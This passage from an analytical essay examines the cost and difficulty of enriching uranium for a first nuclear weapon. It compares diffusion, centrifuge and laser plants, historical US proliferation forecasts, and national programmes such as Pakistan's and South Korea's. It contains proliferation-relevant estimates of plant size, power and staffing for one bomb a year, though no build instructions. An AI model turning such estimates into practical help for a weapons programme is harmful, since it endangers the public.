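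The argument is persuasive about the technology but less so about the decision. Steenbeck and Zippe needed years to develop those ideas, and the Manhattan Project had about two. Its managers could judge only the machine they had, which kept breaking. Wood and colleagues, including Kemp, give a more conventional explanation for the wartime failure, which is that nobody had yet perfected a bearing reliable enough for such speeds. Both accounts can be true, because the parts of a solution may exist for decades before anyone combines them.

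Manufacturing also improved after 1944, including in ordinary workshops. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about his 2014 study, Kemp said that the necessary manufacturing tools were state of the art in the 1950s and that the technical barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". A centrifuge plant therefore became cheaper because a better design made the machine possible and general industrial progress then put it within reach of more countries.

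The United States gained least from the centrifuge in the short run, because it already had three working diffusion plants. In *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, Kemp (2009) describes how the country first led in centrifuge design, gave it up during the war, and then decided that it was not a viable alternative to diffusion. Interest continued in Europe, where Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together and formed the company Urenco. By 1973 the British were removing old diffusion stages at Capenhurst to make room for centrifuges.

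Diffusion still remained in use for a surprisingly long time. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a French diffusion plant that started up in 1978 ran until it was replaced by a centrifuge plant, which began commercial operation only in 2011. Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013, half a century after Union Carbide's trial cascade. The owner of a diffusion plant had already paid for the building, so switching early would have saved only on running costs, while a country with no plant had far more to gain from centrifuges.

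### What the centrifuge saved

An older version of the World Nuclear Association's page *Uranium Enrichment* also gives 50 kWh per SWU for modern centrifuges, while ENEA, the Italian energy research agency, gave 50 to 60 in 2007. Manufacturers keep their machines' performance confidential, so these are round numbers for the whole industry. The table applies the ranges for both processes to the 5,400 SWU from the earlier example.

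| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Separation factor | At most 1.0043 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Stages in series for weapons-grade uranium | Thousands | Tens |
| Electricity per SWU | 2,400 to 3,060 kWh | 50 to 60 kWh |
| Electricity for 5,400 SWU | 13 to 16.5 million kWh | 270,000 to 324,000 kWh |
| Power per square metre | About 10,000 W | About 160 W |
| Staff | 12,000 (K-25, about 20 weapons a year) | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians (Kemp's estimate for one weapon a year) |

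The two staff figures are for plants of different sizes. K-25 employed about 600 people for each weapon a year, which is still many times Kemp's estimate, but the gap is smaller than the one in the table.

The figure of 50 kWh also understates how much power a newcomer would use, because it reflects decades of improvement. In 1973 Abajian and Fishman expected a centrifuge plant to use 10% to 15% as much power as a diffusion plant, or roughly 300 to 460 kWh per SWU. At that rate, 5,400 SWU would take between 1.7 and 2.5 million kWh. Spread over a year, this is an average of 190 to 280 kilowatts, so a single diesel generator could supply a small weapon programme even if its centrifuges were mediocre.

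Almost any government could afford the electricity to enrich uranium for one weapon by diffusion. At ten cents per kWh, the 16.5 million kWh required would cost $1.65 million. The obstacle for most countries was the plant, because nobody could buy a diffusion plant sized for 5,400 SWU and run it as efficiently as Paducah.

Paducah shows that a lower unit cost can do little for a small buyer. It cost $791 million, about the same as K-25 after inflation. By a rough conversion, K-25's 20 weapons a year correspond to about 108,000 SWU, while Paducah's capacity in 1973 was 7.3 million, some 70 times as much. Within about ten years, experience had made diffusion capacity dozens of times cheaper per unit, but diffusion was no easier to afford for a country that wanted only one bomb, because the price of a plant had not fallen.

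In large commercial plants, the centrifuge has not made capacity much cheaper to build. Urenco has invested about $5 billion in its New Mexico plant, which produces 4.3 million SWU a year, according to Power Magazine. That is about $1,160 per SWU of annual capacity. The Paducah diffusion plant cost $108 per SWU of annual capacity to build in 1950s dollars, or around $1,000 in 2010s dollars. The comparison is crude because safety rules, wages and other conditions have changed since, but it shows no dramatic fall. For a commercial operator, most of the saving is in electricity, which made up 40% to 50% of the cost of separative work from diffusion plants.

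Centrifuges, however, made much smaller plants practical. Abajian and Fishman suggested adding centrifuge capacity in units of 2 million SWU a year, less than a quarter of the size they assumed for new diffusion plants, and said that even smaller plants would raise the cost per SWU very little, if at all. Abajian had an interest in this claim as chairman of Electro-Nucleonics, which was developing centrifuge parts for the AEC, and no large centrifuge plant in the West had yet tested it. But the first Urenco plant, at Almelo in the Netherlands, had a capacity of only 25,000 SWU a year, an eighth of the estimate for Pierrelatte. It was a pilot plant, so it proves nothing about cost, but it shows that a small centrifuge plant can work.

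In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) estimated that a centrifuge plant for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator (quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). He thought a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built one by the 1960s, and that in 2014 it might cost "as little as $20 million".

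This is one expert's estimate, worded as the low end of what he thought possible. It looks plausible compared with the cost of commercial plants. For 5,400 SWU a year, $20 million is about $3,700 per SWU of annual capacity, roughly three times what Urenco has invested per SWU. A very small plant with basic machines might well cost more per unit than a large modern one, and the estimate is high enough to allow for that.

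K-25 cost about $7 billion in 2014 dollars, so Kemp's plant would be about 350 times cheaper. A factor of 20 comes from building for one weapon a year instead of 20. The remaining factor of about 17 comes from cheaper capacity, but the diffusion plant at Paducah had already achieved a larger saving than that. Kemp's plant would cost nearly four times as much as Paducah per SWU of annual capacity, but it can be small, which is its advantage for a country seeking a first weapon.

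A centrifuge plant is also much cheaper than the plutonium route. The appendix to the Livermore experiment put the reactor and processing plants for a plutonium weapon at roughly $600 million in today's money, more than 20 times Kemp's $20 million estimate for a centrifuge plant after adjusting for inflation. The two estimates may cover different rates of production, and Kemp's is for people who already know how to make the centrifuges and keep them running.

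## What a centrifuge programme costs a newcomer

A country new to centrifuges has to pay for a plant, which Kemp estimated could cost as little as $20 million, and train a team. The years of training may be a bigger obstacle than the plant. As early as 1960, American officials tried to estimate how long this training would take, because they wanted to know how many countries might use centrifuges to get a bomb.

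### The American forecasts

Union Carbide produced the first forecast in February 1960. *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Hatch and Von Halle, 1960) sorted countries into three classes by industrial strength. Class X countries, such as West Germany and Sweden, had advanced industry and would need about five years to produce highly enriched uranium. Class Y countries, such as Israel and Brazil, had some industry and would need 6.5 years. Class Z countries, such as Cuba and Egypt, had very little industry and would need eight years and help from a class X country.

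On these figures, a lack of industry delayed a country by only about three years. Others in Washington were just as worried. Algie Wells, the AEC's director of international affairs, wrote that same month that 20 to 30 countries besides the United States and West Germany had the skills to develop the centrifuge. According to Time's *Atoms at Retail*, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee warned that weapons-grade material was now within reach of "not just a few but of many nations".

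The 1960 forecast had little evidence behind it. By 1964 Union Carbide had three years of experience with its own machines, and Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) redid the forecast in *Nth Power Evaluation*. The Department of Energy removed their time estimates before releasing the study, but they appear in a summary that the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) sent to the White House. A class X country starting from scratch would now need about eight years instead of five, and a class Y country about 12 instead of 6.5. (The National Security Archive gives nine years for class Y, but the summary gives 12.) A class Z country probably could not develop a centrifuge on its own. The engineers had become more pessimistic, presumably because experience had shown them how much work it takes to get from a spinning centrifuge to a producing plant.

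The summary also gives times for countries that knew the details of the American work, which are five years for class X, seven for class Y and nine for class Z. That knowledge would save a class X country three years and a class Y country five, and it would give a class Z country a chance it otherwise lacked. Countries with less industry therefore gained more from it. The times in the 1960 study now looked realistic only for a country that had American designs.

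Levin and colleagues estimated costs for a plant that makes 50 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. They thought a year's output was enough for at least one weapon. It contains 45 kg of U-235, or 1.8 times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg. The table gives their figures for the machines available in 1963, in dollars of the time.

| | Class X | Class Y | Class Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the 1965 summary | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | Brazil, Israel, India | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan |
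| Capital | $30.8 million | $37.1 million | $43.5 million |
| Running cost per year | $4.0 million | $4.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Operating staff | 309 | 374 | 438 |
| Technical staff among them | 21 | 26 | 30 |
| Construction time | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Time to material for a first weapon, with American designs | 5 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| The same, without them | 8 years | 12 years | Probably out of reach |

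Prices have risen roughly tenfold since then, judging by the conversion of the Livermore experiment's $60 million to about $600 million today. In today's money, a class Z country would pay about $435 million for the plant and about $45 million a year to run it. Levin and colleagues thought this would be "quite a burden" on such an economy, and that only a highly motivated government would take it on.

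These figures depend on some generous assumptions. Levin and colleagues estimated what the plant would cost in the United States, then adjusted the result for each class's industry. The plant costs about 20% more in a class Y country than in a class X country, and about 40% more in a class Z country. The 40% is only an informed guess, because no class Z country had ever built such a plant. The estimates include converting the ore and shaping the finished metal, but the centrifuge plant accounts for more than 90% of the capital. They exclude the weapon itself, which the country might develop while it built the plant. They also exclude the research needed to develop a working centrifuge, because they assume the country is copying a known machine and already has the drawings.

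In the forecasts, construction takes only about half of the time. A class Z country with full American designs would spend 4.8 of its nine years building. It would spend most of the rest learning to make the machines and run them together, and some waiting for enough product. Drawings shorten the learning but do not eliminate it, as James Frank's remark about stolen blueprints would suggest.

The study also shows how quickly engineers expected the cost of a fixed output to fall. To make the same 50 kg a year in a class X country, Zippe's original machines would have cost $107 million and needed 867 operating staff. The 1963 machines would cost $30.8 million and need 309 staff. An improved model, which Levin and colleagues expected within about three years, would bring this down to $13.9 million and 153 staff, and the best machine they could foresee, five to ten years away, to $6.5 million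 and 66. They put the likely saving over the 1963 machines at up to 75%, which they thought would make the project much more feasible for a class Z country.

These projections provide a check on Kemp's $20 million estimate. The best machine comes to about $65 million in today's money, or about $36 million per weapon of annual capacity if a weapon takes 25 kg of U-235. That is fairly close to Kemp's 2014 figure, which would be a little under $30 million today. The 1963 machines come to about $170 million per weapon of annual capacity, about six times Kemp's adjusted figure. Half a century of better manufacturing could explain much of that gap, but a real newcomer might still pay several times Kemp's minimum.

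Levin and colleagues also costed a plant with ten times the output. In a class X country, the larger plant needed 8.5 times as much capital, so the small plant needed only about 18% more capital per kilogram of annual output. This supports Abajian and Fishman's later claim that centrifuge plants can be small without a large penalty, at least for construction. The small plant's running costs per kilogram were about three-quarters higher because it needed more staff for the same output.

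The centrifuge was already the cheaper route on paper, but it was not the obvious choice for a country that wanted a bomb in the 1960s, because it carried a higher risk of producing no weapon. On the Livermore appendix's figures, the plutonium route cost more, but not many times more. Published work on reactors was also plentiful, while centrifuge designs were increasingly secret. Levin and colleagues thought the choice "not clear cut" for a class X country. For a class Y country that wanted only a few weapons in secret, they preferred plutonium because it was more certain to work. A country with no centrifuge programme of its own, and no access to anyone else's, was unlikely to choose centrifuges.

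### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes

Fifty years later, Kemp could compare forecasts like these with what countries had done. For his 2014 article, he studied the history of centrifuge programmes around the world and the machine's technical demands. He told MIT News that the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

Accounts of the article give different totals. The abstract refers to 20 countries, while MIT News and a Nextgov press report, *Expert* (2014), both give 21 programmes. The two totals agree if one country had two programmes. Accounts also differ on how many succeeded independently. The retired British diplomat Peter Jenkins wrote in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states had built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov reports that 14 countries got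 centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which is a slightly different achievement. On either count, about two-thirds of the programmes succeeded more or less on their own.

Some of these programmes were tiny. Australia's began in the 1960s with two people, a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and had between three and six researchers for its first three years. That is fewer than the 15 people Union Carbide used for its trial cascade, though the Australians had no production plant to build.

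Kemp concluded that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could block. If general industrial progress was enough to make this possible, even countries that did no nuclear research have moved closer to a bomb by acquiring better workshops and more engineers.

The survey supports this conclusion less well for countries with hardly any industry. The independent successes that MIT News names, Italy and Sweden, were both class X countries in the American studies, so Levin and colleagues would have predicted their success. Kemp cites the once-secret American studies as support, but according to the 1964 study, a class Z country would need both designs and imported machines. His claim about today's developing countries therefore holds only if most of them have reached the level that Brazil or Sweden had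 in 1964. That is plausible for many of them, but few have tried to build centrifuges, so there is little direct evidence.

A survey of countries that had centrifuge programmes also leaves out any government that judged the problem too hard and never started, so the success rate among all countries that might have wanted a centrifuge could be lower than two-thirds.

*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation in the US Department of Energy's research archive, takes the opposite view. It concludes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the countries that caused most concern, could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit purchases abroad. The purchases are not in doubt, but they don't prove that these countries were unable to make the same parts more slowly, because a government in a hurry will buy what it can get. According to Jenkins's summary, Kemp accepts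 that export controls make the work harder, because a country then has to develop everything itself and deal with the faults that follow. The two sides disagree over whether a country cut off from imports would fail or just take longer. The history of the most worrying programmes cannot settle this, since all of them found suppliers.

### Pakistan, Libya and Iraq

Pakistan is a good test of the 1964 forecast, which placed it in class Z. In about 1972 its government decided to seek a weapon. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco. Pakistan then bought equipment with both civil and military uses from several foreign suppliers, and within a few years it had set up a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. Khan later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

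By most accounts Pakistan had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft. The American study had forecast nine years for a class Z country with designs and foreign equipment. The match is partly luck, because the designs were European and the machines were more advanced than those of 1963. Still, the study was right about what a country with little industry would need. Pakistan was poor but could pay for the plant, and it stole the knowledge it lacked.

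Oil gave Libya far more money than Pakistan relative to its size, and Khan's network sold it designs and parts. Libya gave up its centrifuge programme in 2003 without producing any weapons-grade uranium. If the price of the equipment had been the main obstacle, Libya should have done better than Pakistan.

Iraq's record is harder to interpret. In the 1980s it worked on several enrichment methods at once, including an electromagnetic process like the one at Y-12, and turned to centrifuges relatively late. The 1991 Gulf War ended the effort before Iraq had made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The programme was slow and expensive, but nobody knows what it would have achieved with a few more years.

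Hymans thinks failures like these are typical of recent weapons programmes. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counted seven countries that launched a dedicated weapons programme before 1970. All of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they had taken about 17 years. If enrichment had become much easier, the later programmes should have been quicker.

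Hymans's explanation is poor management. A weapons programme depends on scientists and engineers who can set realistic goals and admit mistakes. In many of the countries that have sought weapons since 1970, the ruler governs through personal favour and fear. Such a ruler tends to appoint people for loyalty, set impossible deadlines and punish bad news. Engineers learn to hide problems, and the best lose interest or leave. A cheaper machine does not help such a programme much, because the state will waste it as readily as an expensive one.

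The slowdown may have other causes. Most countries that began after 1970 had to hide their work, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made a weapons programme a breach of international law for its members. They also faced export controls and sanctions, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Secrecy and interruptions would delay even a well-run programme. Of the three later programmes that succeeded, in South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, only Pakistan's got its first fissile material from centrifuges, so the 17-year average is a poor measure of how long the centrifuge route takes.

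Kemp concedes part of Hymans's case. He told MIT News that knowing how to run a research and development programme is "still a hard part". He named Libya, and "possibly Iraq", as countries held back by their political and bureaucratic institutions. He expected this to remain a barrier for "a small subset" of future cases, and said technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse. On this view, export controls work best against badly run states, because they cope least well when they have to make a part they had planned to buy.

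The two men differ mainly over how common such states are, and much of the difference arises because they count different countries. Kemp's survey includes countries that wanted centrifuges for civil purposes, a group that contains most of the world's well-run countries. Hymans counts only countries that set out to build a bomb. Well-governed countries with strong allies rarely do so, so his group has a larger share of isolated and badly governed states. Both can be right, because most countries could build a centrifuge plant, while those that most want one for weapons may be worse than average at building it.

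On this argument, a price of $20 million, or even $435 million, assumes a competent organisation. A government that cannot maintain one will also lose money and years to false starts, so cheaper centrifuges hardly reduce its total cost.

### Why few countries built weapons

Pakistan's is the only new arsenal whose first fissile material came from centrifuges. India and North Korea used plutonium in their first tests, in 1974 and 2006, and North Korea added centrifuges later. South Africa used uranium enriched by its own aerodynamic process. Yet of the roughly ten countries thought to have sought a weapon since 1970, eight worked on centrifuges at some stage.

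A larger group of countries had the technology and did not use it for weapons. In 1964 Levin and colleagues found four foreign countries outside the Communist bloc that were seriously trying to develop centrifuges: West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan. Brazil had a small interest. They warned that the leaders behind such programmes "may well be interested in eventually using the centrifuge process" for weapons. Britain already had the bomb. West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all went on to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and none of them has built a weapon. Wells put the number of capable countries at 20 to 30 in 1960, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today, so cost and skill cannot explain most of the restraint.

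One reason is that West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons, so they had less need of their own. This reliance also gave the United States leverage. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* argues that the United States stopped West Germany from seeking weapons largely by threatening to reduce its military support. But Sweden, which was neutral, and Brazil, which had no American nuclear guarantee, did not build nuclear weapons either.

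Economic pressure reaches more countries than alliances do. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that a government that depends on trade with the United States foresees the penalty and never starts a programme. Sanctions then fall only on governments that have already decided they can bear them and are least likely to give in. On this account, the failures in Pakistan and North Korea, which built weapons in spite of sanctions, give a misleading picture of how well sanctions work. The argument is hard to test, because a programme that never started leaves few traces, but it fits Kemp's observation that most states would rather keep strong economic and political ties than have a weapon they do not urgently need. Pakistan's case also fits, in a different way, since the National Security Archive describes the American effort to stop it as half-hearted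 because Washington had other Cold War priorities.

The role of treaties and norms is more disputed. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which by 2014 included every state except Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and newly independent South Sudan. He counted only nine members that had carried out secret nuclear activities or were suspected of doing so. All but Iraq and Syria had given them up, by choice or under persuasion, well short of a weapon. He thinks members value the treaty because it spares them an arms race with their neighbours. They may also fear being attacked before their first weapon is ready.

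Most explanations of why states seek or avoid nuclear weapons treat the treaty as marginal or irrelevant, according to a memo from the Stanton Foundation, an American charity that funds research on nuclear security. One good reason to doubt the treaty's influence is that a country may sign because it has already decided not to build a bomb. That objection is weaker for members that began secret work and then stopped. For them, the treaty at least made the work illegal, gave other governments grounds to act and made it easier for opponents at home to object.

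Kemp offers a further reason, which depends on the centrifuge itself. He thinks most countries that mastered the technology seem content to be able to build weapons "just in case they need them at a future time". A country that could have a bomb within a year or two gets some of the benefit without the sanctions, the expense of an arsenal or the alarm among its neighbours. If this is right, cheaper enrichment may in some cases have reduced the number of arsenals by making it safer to wait. Motives are hard to establish, though, because a country that wants reactor fuel builds much the same plant as one that wants the option of a weapon. Levin and colleagues had already noted that a workable centrifuge provides the capability whatever its purpose.

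Of these reasons, dependence on other countries seems to explain the most. It distinguishes West Germany and Japan, which had much to lose, from North Korea, which had little. It also helps explain why Pakistan went ahead, since Pakistan had a nuclear-armed rival next door and an American ally unwilling to press it hard. Sweden and Brazil suggest that a country without an urgent threat may hold back even when nobody is protecting it.

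This restraint is not permanent. Kemp worried in 2014 about states that have few ties to lose or that believe their survival is at stake, and he thought the crisis in Ukraine might lead more governments to reconsider the value of nuclear weapons. An alliance can weaken within a few years. If a country then decided to build a weapon, and already had centrifuges and people who knew how to run them, it would no longer face the eight or 12 years forecast in 1964.

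## Whether laser enrichment lowers the cost further

Diffusion plants and centrifuges both sort uranium by weight. Since the early 1970s, governments and companies have tried to sort it with laser light instead. In November 2026, an American company received permission to build the first commercial laser plant. So far, lasers have not made a first weapon cheaper. Nobody enriches uranium commercially with them, and no country has disclosed using them to make material for a bomb. They might lower the cost in future, but there is less left to save than when centrifuges replaced diffusion.

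### How light can separate isotopes

An atom or molecule absorbs only certain colours of light, which depend on the spacing between its energy levels. The nuclei of U-235 and U-238 differ slightly in mass and size, which shifts these levels, so the two isotopes absorb slightly different colours. A lamp emits too broad a range of colours to excite only one isotope. A laser can produce light of very nearly a single colour, so engineers can choose one that U-235 absorbs and U-238 mostly does not. The U-235 gains energy from the light, and a second step uses that difference in energy to separate the isotopes.

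The small difference in mass between U-235 and U-238 limits the separation factor of one pass of gaseous diffusion to 1.0043. Laser enrichment uses light instead and does not have this limit. If a laser energised every U-235 atom and no U-238 atoms, one pass could in theory separate them completely, as Power Magazine's *SILEX Process Promises Third-Generation Uranium Enrichment Technology for U.S.* (2013) explains.

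Real laser machines fall short of perfect separation because the light misses some of the U-235, energised atoms pass their energy to neighbouring atoms, and the collecting step picks up some of both isotopes. The size of these effects depends on the engineering, so an outsider cannot calculate a laser machine's performance from the physics alone, although this is possible for the best possible diffusion barrier.

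A high separation factor is also of little use if the machine processes very little uranium, as was the case with the calutrons at Y-12. According to Power Magazine, how far one stage of laser enrichment enriches uranium and how much it can process were both unknown or classified in 2013.

### The American atomic and molecular programmes

Two American weapons laboratories ran rival programmes in the 1970s. Livermore, which had organised the Nth country experiment, worked with single atoms. Its scientists vaporised uranium metal and used lasers to knock an electron off the U-235 atoms. This gave those atoms an electric charge, so a charged surface could collect them and leave the neutral U-238 behind. The method became known as atomic vapour laser isotope separation, or AVLIS. Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped to found the laboratory, disapproved of using metal vapour, according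 to a history from Optica, the optics society. Livermore was nonetheless the first to report enriching uranium with lasers.

Los Alamos worked with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that diffusion plants and centrifuges use. Its molecular process used one laser to energise the molecules containing U-235 and another to break them up. Each pass changed the uranium's chemical form, so the plant had to convert it back before the next. Power Magazine describes the molecular process as less efficient than Livermore's AVLIS and up to four times as energy-intensive. The Department of Energy eventually dropped it in favour of AVLIS.

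In 1985 the US government named AVLIS as a possible replacement for its diffusion plants. By the early 1990s it had spent about $1.55 billion over about 15 years on the uranium process and a related one for plutonium, according to the National Academies. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later put the total at about $2 billion. In the late 1990s the laboratory was using an integrated, full-scale pilot plant to test commercial uranium enrichment.

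A commercial plant still needed funding. In 1991 *Uranium Enrichment*, a review by Congress's auditors, raised the option of giving AVLIS to a proposed government corporation, which would then have had to convince private financiers to fund it. The corporation became USEC, which the government later privatised. USEC stopped the project in June 1999, having spent about $100 million on it since privatisation. USEC (1999) explained that, given the trend in enrichment prices, the plant would earn "too low a rate of return on investment for the risk involved" even if the remaining problems were solved.

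This failure is limited evidence about whether lasers would suit a government that wants a weapon, because USEC was comparing AVLIS with what it could earn by selling enrichment on a falling market, and such a government wouldn't need to sell any. But developing the technology still cost two billion dollars, 100 times Kemp's lowest estimate for a small centrifuge plant. The comparison is unfair to lasers in one respect, because Livermore had to invent its process, while Kemp's figure is for a machine that people already understand. A country starting its own laser programme today would still have to reinvent much of the process, since the important details are secret.

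### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea showed that a small group could enrich uranium with lasers in a laboratory. On 23 August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had done so in 2000, using an AVLIS process. The country had promised to declare all such work under its safeguards agreement, but had previously told the agency that its laser programme used no nuclear material.

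About 14 scientists took part in the experiments, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The government said that it had learned of them recently and that only the institute's president had authorised them. The scientists started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium and produced 200 mg of enriched uranium. Its average enrichment was about 10%, and some of it reached 77%, not far below weapons grade.

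But 200 milligrams at 10% enrichment contains only about 20 milligrams of U-235, less than a millionth of the IAEA's 25 kg. The experiments also followed decades of work. The institute began elementary laser research in the mid-1960s, moved on to molecular separation in the 1970s and 1980s and to AVLIS in the 1990s, and had foreign help with its lasers. The experiments are good evidence that a capable research institute can reach high enrichment with lasers, but very weak evidence that it could produce kilograms.

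The agency had asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It did not let inspectors in until March 2004, after it had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access and requires fuller declarations. Even then it did not let them take samples. South Korea disclosed the experiments five months later, in its first declaration under the protocol. In its conclusion that November, the agency's board called the failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004).

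The scientists described the work as part of a broader project to separate isotopes of other elements, such as gadolinium and thallium. A laboratory can have good civil reasons to develop almost every skill that laser enrichment requires. Centrifuge programmes can also serve either civil or military purposes, but a civil laser laboratory can develop its skills without handling uranium and switch to it later.

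### SILEX and the plant at Paducah

The process with the best commercial prospects is SILEX, short for Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation. Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve developed it in the 1990s at the Australian company Silex Systems. Like the Los Alamos process, it uses uranium hexafluoride, but it does not need to break up the molecules. The laser light changes how the molecules containing U-235 move in a stream of gas, and the machine draws off a richer part and a poorer part. The companies and governments involved keep the details secret.

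USEC helped pay for SILEX from 1996 to 2002, so it was already backing a second laser process when it gave up on AVLIS. General Electric bought a licence in 2006, and Hitachi and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco later joined it in a company called Global Laser Enrichment. In September 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the company to build a plant in North Carolina with a capacity of 6 million SWU a year. As of 2013, the company expected to reach peak production in 2020.

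GLE never built the plant because of poor market conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence*. It gave up the licence in January 2021, when General Electric and Hitachi transferred ownership to Silex (now 51%) and Cameco (49%), according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* page. But the company kept its test equipment running in North Carolina and scaled it up from laboratory to industrial size. By 2025 it reported more than $550 million of private spending on engineering, design, manufacturing and licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment technology moves to next level*.

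Old waste and higher enrichment prices have given the project a second chance. The diffusion plants left a lot of U-235 in their tails. Wald's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* puts some of the American stock at 0.3% to 0.4% U-235, about half the natural level. Under a 2016 contract, Global Laser Enrichment can take more than 200,000 tonnes of these tails from the Department of Energy's old diffusion site at Paducah. It plans to enrich them back to the natural level and sell the product as a substitute for mined uranium. Silex's *Full Year Operational Update* (2026) gives a long-term contract price of about $180 per SWU, compared with the average of $107 that Citizendium reported for 2023.

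The company finished a large-scale demonstration in 2025. That October, an outside firm that Silex does not name confirmed that the technology had reached level 6, a working pilot plant, on the Department of Energy's nine-level scale of technical maturity. Level 7 requires full-scale equipment to work under realistic conditions, and Silex was still designing and demonstrating that equipment in August 2026. The assessment covered maturity, not cost. Almost all public information about the technology's cost and efficiency comes from Silex and Global Laser Enrichment, which need investors. *SILEX*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that independent verification remains limited.

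The NRC licensed the Paducah plant on 30 November 2026 after a 16-month review, two months shorter than planned (NRC, 2026). The licence allows up to 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium a year and up to 6 million SWU of enrichment, with products of up to 8% U-235, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The owners have not yet made a final decision to invest. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026), a local radio report, puts the cost at $1.76 billion, with construction due to start in 2027 and production by 2030. The same company held a licence for a plant of the same capacity from 2012 to 2021, so the new licence does not guarantee that the plant will be built.

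There is no good evidence yet that laser capacity is cheaper to build than centrifuge capacity, because nobody has said publicly how much capacity the announced $1.76 billion covers. If it covers all 6 million SWU a year, each SWU of annual capacity would cost about $290, a quarter of the $1,160 that Urenco has invested at its centrifuge plant in New Mexico. But the plant's first job, producing 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium a year from waste, needs much less capacity. If the plant depletes the waste from 0.35% U-235 to between 0.1% and 0.2%, Dirac's formula gives between 1.3 and 2.2 million SWU a year. If the money covers only that much, the cost is between $800 and $1,400 per SWU of annual capacity, about the same as Urenco's. The plant may also cost more than announced, as first plants often do.

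Other companies are further behind. ASP Isotopes, a South African firm, is developing a laser process for uranium and other elements. It has an agreement with TerraPower, an American reactor company that needs fuel enriched to a higher level than usual. Several of the other new enrichment projects in the United States use centrifuges, including the plant that the French company Orano has applied to build in Tennessee. World Nuclear News reports that all commercial enrichment capacity today uses centrifuges.

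### Snyder's estimate for a small laser plant

The Paducah plant would be more than 600 times too large for a first weapon, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a small secret plant. In *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, Ryan Snyder (2016) tried to estimate how good a small plant's lasers would have to be, how much space and energy it would need, and what skills its staff would need. SILEX is secret, so Snyder modelled the kind of process that published physics suggests it might be.

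*Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium*, a later talk by Snyder (2021), reports that a plant covering about 300 square metres, smaller than a basketball court, could produce 32.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. That is slightly more than the IAEA's benchmark for one weapon. The plant would need about 9,000 SWU, compared with 5,400 in the earlier example, partly because it makes more product and presumably also because it extracts more of the U-235 from its feed. It would use less than 10 kWh per SWU, compared with 50 for Urenco's centrifuges.

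The table applies these figures and those from the earlier sections to a plant of 9,000 SWU a year, with electricity again at ten cents per kWh.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Modern centrifuges | Snyder's laser model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 22 to 28 million kWh | 450,000 kWh | Under 90,000 kWh |
| Cost of that electricity | $2.2 to $2.8 million | $45,000 | Under $9,000 |
| Floor area | Not practical at this size | About 190 to 320 square metres | About 300 square metres |

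Lasers would cut electricity use by a factor of five or more, but this would save only about $36,000 a year, a negligible amount for a weapons programme. Wald similarly expects lasers to be a modest improvement for commercial plants compared with the jump from diffusion to centrifuges.

The floor-area estimates are more surprising, because they suggest that a plant with the best centrifuges would be about as small as Snyder's. The lower figure for centrifuges comes from scaling down Kemp's gymnasium-sized plant, and the higher one from Wood and colleagues' 160 watts per square metre. Neither is exact, because offices and support equipment do not shrink in proportion. Snyder himself told his audience only that lasers need less space than "most" centrifuge designs, and he put a question mark next to Urenco's.

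*The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, contrasts Snyder's plant with commercial centrifuge plants that often cover tens of thousands of square metres. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since those plants fuel many reactors and Snyder's makes material for one bomb a year. A fairer comparison is with a newcomer's centrifuge plant, which would use older and weaker machines. Kemp thought such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria. A laser plant might well need less space and power than that, although a newcomer's first lasers would probably also perform worse than Snyder's model assumes.

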